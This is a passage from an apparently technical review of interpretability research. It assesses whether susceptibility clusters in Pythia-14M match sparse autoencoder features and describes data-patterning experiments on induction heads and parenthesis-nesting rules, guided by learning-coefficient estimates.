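The noise version also failed to separate opening from closing quotation marks, so the posterior adds something, but the noise version still found more than half as many clusters. Those 288 clusters may still be meaningful, because the covariance uses the network's losses at the perturbed weights. But they show that interpretable clusters alone aren't strong evidence for singular learning theory.

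### Matching clusters to dictionary features

Gordon and colleagues then asked whether SAEs find the same patterns. No trained SAEs were available for Pythia-14M, so they used SAEs for layers 2 to 4 of Pythia-70M, each with 32,768 entries. For every cluster:

1. Take up to 30 of its tokens, each in a window of about 60 tokens, and run Pythia-70M on the windows.
2. Count a feature as active on a token if its activation is at least 0.1 and in the top tenth of its values in that window.
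3. Rank the features by their average activation on the cluster's tokens.
4. Among the top-ranked features, accept the first one that is active on at least 80% of the tokens.

By this rule, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a matching feature. As a baseline, the researchers measured how often each matched feature was active on tokens from 20 other clusters chosen at random. Almost all the matched features were active on less than 5% of these tokens. For example, one cluster contains "True" and "False" as answers to math problems. Its feature was active on 90% of the cluster's tokens and 0.2% of the baseline tokens.

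In the main text, a match must have a low baseline, while the appendix requires only the 80% threshold. This makes little difference because nearly all the baselines are low. But the baseline measures how specific the matched features are, which leaves open the important question of how many clusters would match by chance.

A feature can be active on only about a tenth of the positions in a window, so even with 98,304 features to choose from, there should be almost no chance that one is active on 24 of 30 unrelated tokens. But many clusters consist of one token repeated in similar contexts, and a feature that detects that token wherever it appears would match the cluster without responding to the context.

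Gordon and colleagues list at least five clusters of opening parentheses, some from function calls and some from multiple-choice questions. A feature that fired on every opening parenthesis could match all five. The researchers' baseline of 20 random clusters would usually not reveal this, because it would include one of the other four only about 15% of the time, and a single such cluster would raise the baseline by just five percentage points. A stricter baseline would use the same token in other contexts.

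Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on randomized networks also produce features that fire on one or a few tokens, so a match with a single-token cluster doesn't show that the SAE feature is learned. Matches with clusters that group different tokens by function, such as the variable names, are better evidence. Separate match rates for the two kinds of cluster would help.

The 80% cutoff also affects the result. With 30 tokens, a feature active on 70% of a cluster has about a 16% chance of passing, and one active on exactly 80% has about a 39% chance of failing. We don't know how quickly the match rate would change at other cutoffs.

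The use of two models is easier to fix. Gordon and colleagues found that the Pythia-14M clusters still held together when they recomputed the susceptibilities in models of up to 1.4 billion weights, which makes the comparison more reasonable. They also found 254 clusters in Pythia-70M, and matching these to the SAEs from the same model would remove the difference.

A more fundamental limit is that the clusters contain tokens, while the question here concerns directions. A match shows that an SAE entry fires on the right tokens, which depends on its encoder, but doesn't test whether its decoder direction is the one the network uses. The comparison also only looks for features that match each cluster, without checking whether each feature has a matching cluster. Even if all 259 matches involved different features, they would cover less than 0.3% of the three dictionaries, so the result gives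 almost no information about how many dictionary features are spurious.

### What a missing match can mean

Almost half the clusters have no match, for several possible reasons. The pattern could exist in Pythia-14M but not in Pythia-70M, or the larger model could represent it outside layers 2 to 4. Several features could jointly represent the pattern, with none active on 80% of the tokens. The cluster could also be an artifact of the clustering method. Gordon and colleagues also note that their method puts each token in at most one cluster, whereas several SAE features normally fire on the same token. A feature might therefore correspond to a different pattern in the text from the one that defined the cluster.

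The SAE may also have missed the pattern. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* attributes the differences between SAEs to the many local optima of their training objective, and finds that larger SAEs seem to diverge more. It recommends thinking of features as useful divisions of activation space that can be divided further. On this view, a cluster and a dictionary could divide the same learned structure differently, and the lack of a match between them wouldn't count against either.

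The lack of a matching cluster is even weaker evidence that a dictionary feature is spurious. The clustering method discards the dense central mass of tokens, so a feature that fires mostly on those tokens has no cluster to match. The sampler may also fail to detect the feature's pattern. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, LLC estimates are insensitive to modes below a threshold that depends on the data. In effect, the estimates describe the data without its weakest patterns, and the inverse temperature controls how much detail remains.

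Their theorem concerns LLC estimates, but susceptibilities come from the same kind of sampler and may well have the same limitation. A network could then learn a rare pattern, and an SAE could find it, without either measure detecting it. The same limitation could explain a low feature-targeted LLC, since a rarely active feature contributes little to the average loss.

### Choosing between two algorithms

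Changing what a network learns is a stronger test of these measures than describing it afterwards. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet use susceptibilities to choose changes to the training data that should produce a particular internal structure.

Their first experiment studied induction heads in a two-layer language model. They used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely associated with the induction circuit, then trained new models in which these tokens counted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as usual, with four models at each weight. At weight 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At higher weights they formed earlier, and models at the highest weight often had three instead of one or two. This suggests that susceptibilities can identify the data behind a learned structure. But these tokens were largely repeated sequences, and anyone who knows what induction heads do would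 expect them to need repetition in the data.

The second experiment used the LLC directly. The task was to decide whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data left out every incorrectly nested string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, such as "))((", so two rules fit the data perfectly. The Nested rule checks the order, while the Equal-Count rule only compares the totals. The omitted strings show which rule a network has learned, because Nested rejects them and Equal-Count accepts them.

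Both rules have essentially zero training loss, so a Bayesian learner should prefer the one with the lower LLC. For each training string, Wang and Murfet estimated how much giving it more weight would raise the LLC of networks that follow each rule. Two kinds of string affected the rules differently:

- "Almost nested" strings would be correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. Adding more of them should raise the LLC of Nested networks.
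- "Almost equal" strings have two extra parentheses of one kind and tend to close more than they have opened. Adding more of them should raise the LLC of Equal-Count networks.

Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them gives the network no evidence about which rule is right. Wang and Murfet trained 100 new networks on each dataset and tested them on the omitted strings. Accuracy near 0 means a network follows Equal-Count, and accuracy near 1 means it follows Nested.

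| Training data | Intended change in the LLC | Estimated change in the LLC | Mean accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Higher for Nested | Higher for Nested, negligible for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Higher for Equal-Count | Lower for both, especially Nested | 0.497 |

After the first intervention, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count, as planned. The second also moved the networks in the intended direction, but the LLC of Equal-Count networks fell instead of rising. Nested gained a relative advantage in LLC only because its own LLC fell further. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data may have been too large for a method based on infinitesimal changes.

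After both interventions, the rule whose LLC fell relative to the other became more common. This supports the idea that the LLC affects which solution training finds, but there were only two interventions, and random guessing would get both directions right a quarter of the time. The first result could also be explained if extra strings with unequal totals teach the network to count. That wouldn't explain the second result, because the "almost equal" strings also have unequal totals and moved the networks towards Nested.

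The result is less useful for identifying learned features, because the networks learned their rule regardless of its LLC. The networks could still be useful for testing the feature-targeted LLC. A direction that tracks whether closing parentheses have outnumbered opening ones at any point in a string should matter in a Nested network, but an Equal-Count network doesn't need to track this.

### Later work on dictionaries

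Four searches of the preprint server arXiv on 5 December 2026 found no study that estimates an LLC, a refined LLC or a susceptibility for individual dictionary features, or an LLC for an SAE itself. The searches didn't cover forums or the wider web, so they may have missed a follow-up by other people to the GPT-2 experiment, which itself appeared only as a forum post.

The closest later work found is the study of Pythia-1B by Ji and colleagues, from November 2026, which measures attention heads and MLPs. At a high inverse temperature, the LLC estimate becomes roughly a count of constrained directions. Across all components, changes in this count tracked changes in the effect of ablation. But once a component had joined the bracket circuit, the count didn't track the growth of its role. If features behave similarly, a feature could become more important during training without its LLC rising.

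Estimating the LLC of an SAE would be straightforward, but the result would depend on how much of its dictionary the SAE uses. A dictionary entry that never fires adds nothing to λ, like the ignored feature in a 5-gon, because small changes to its weights have no effect. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that measuring how much of a dictionary is in use doesn't establish that the active entries are features of the model. The language model's weights don't appear in the SAE's loss, so the SAE's LLC can't show whether those weights were trained to compute any of the SAE's directions.
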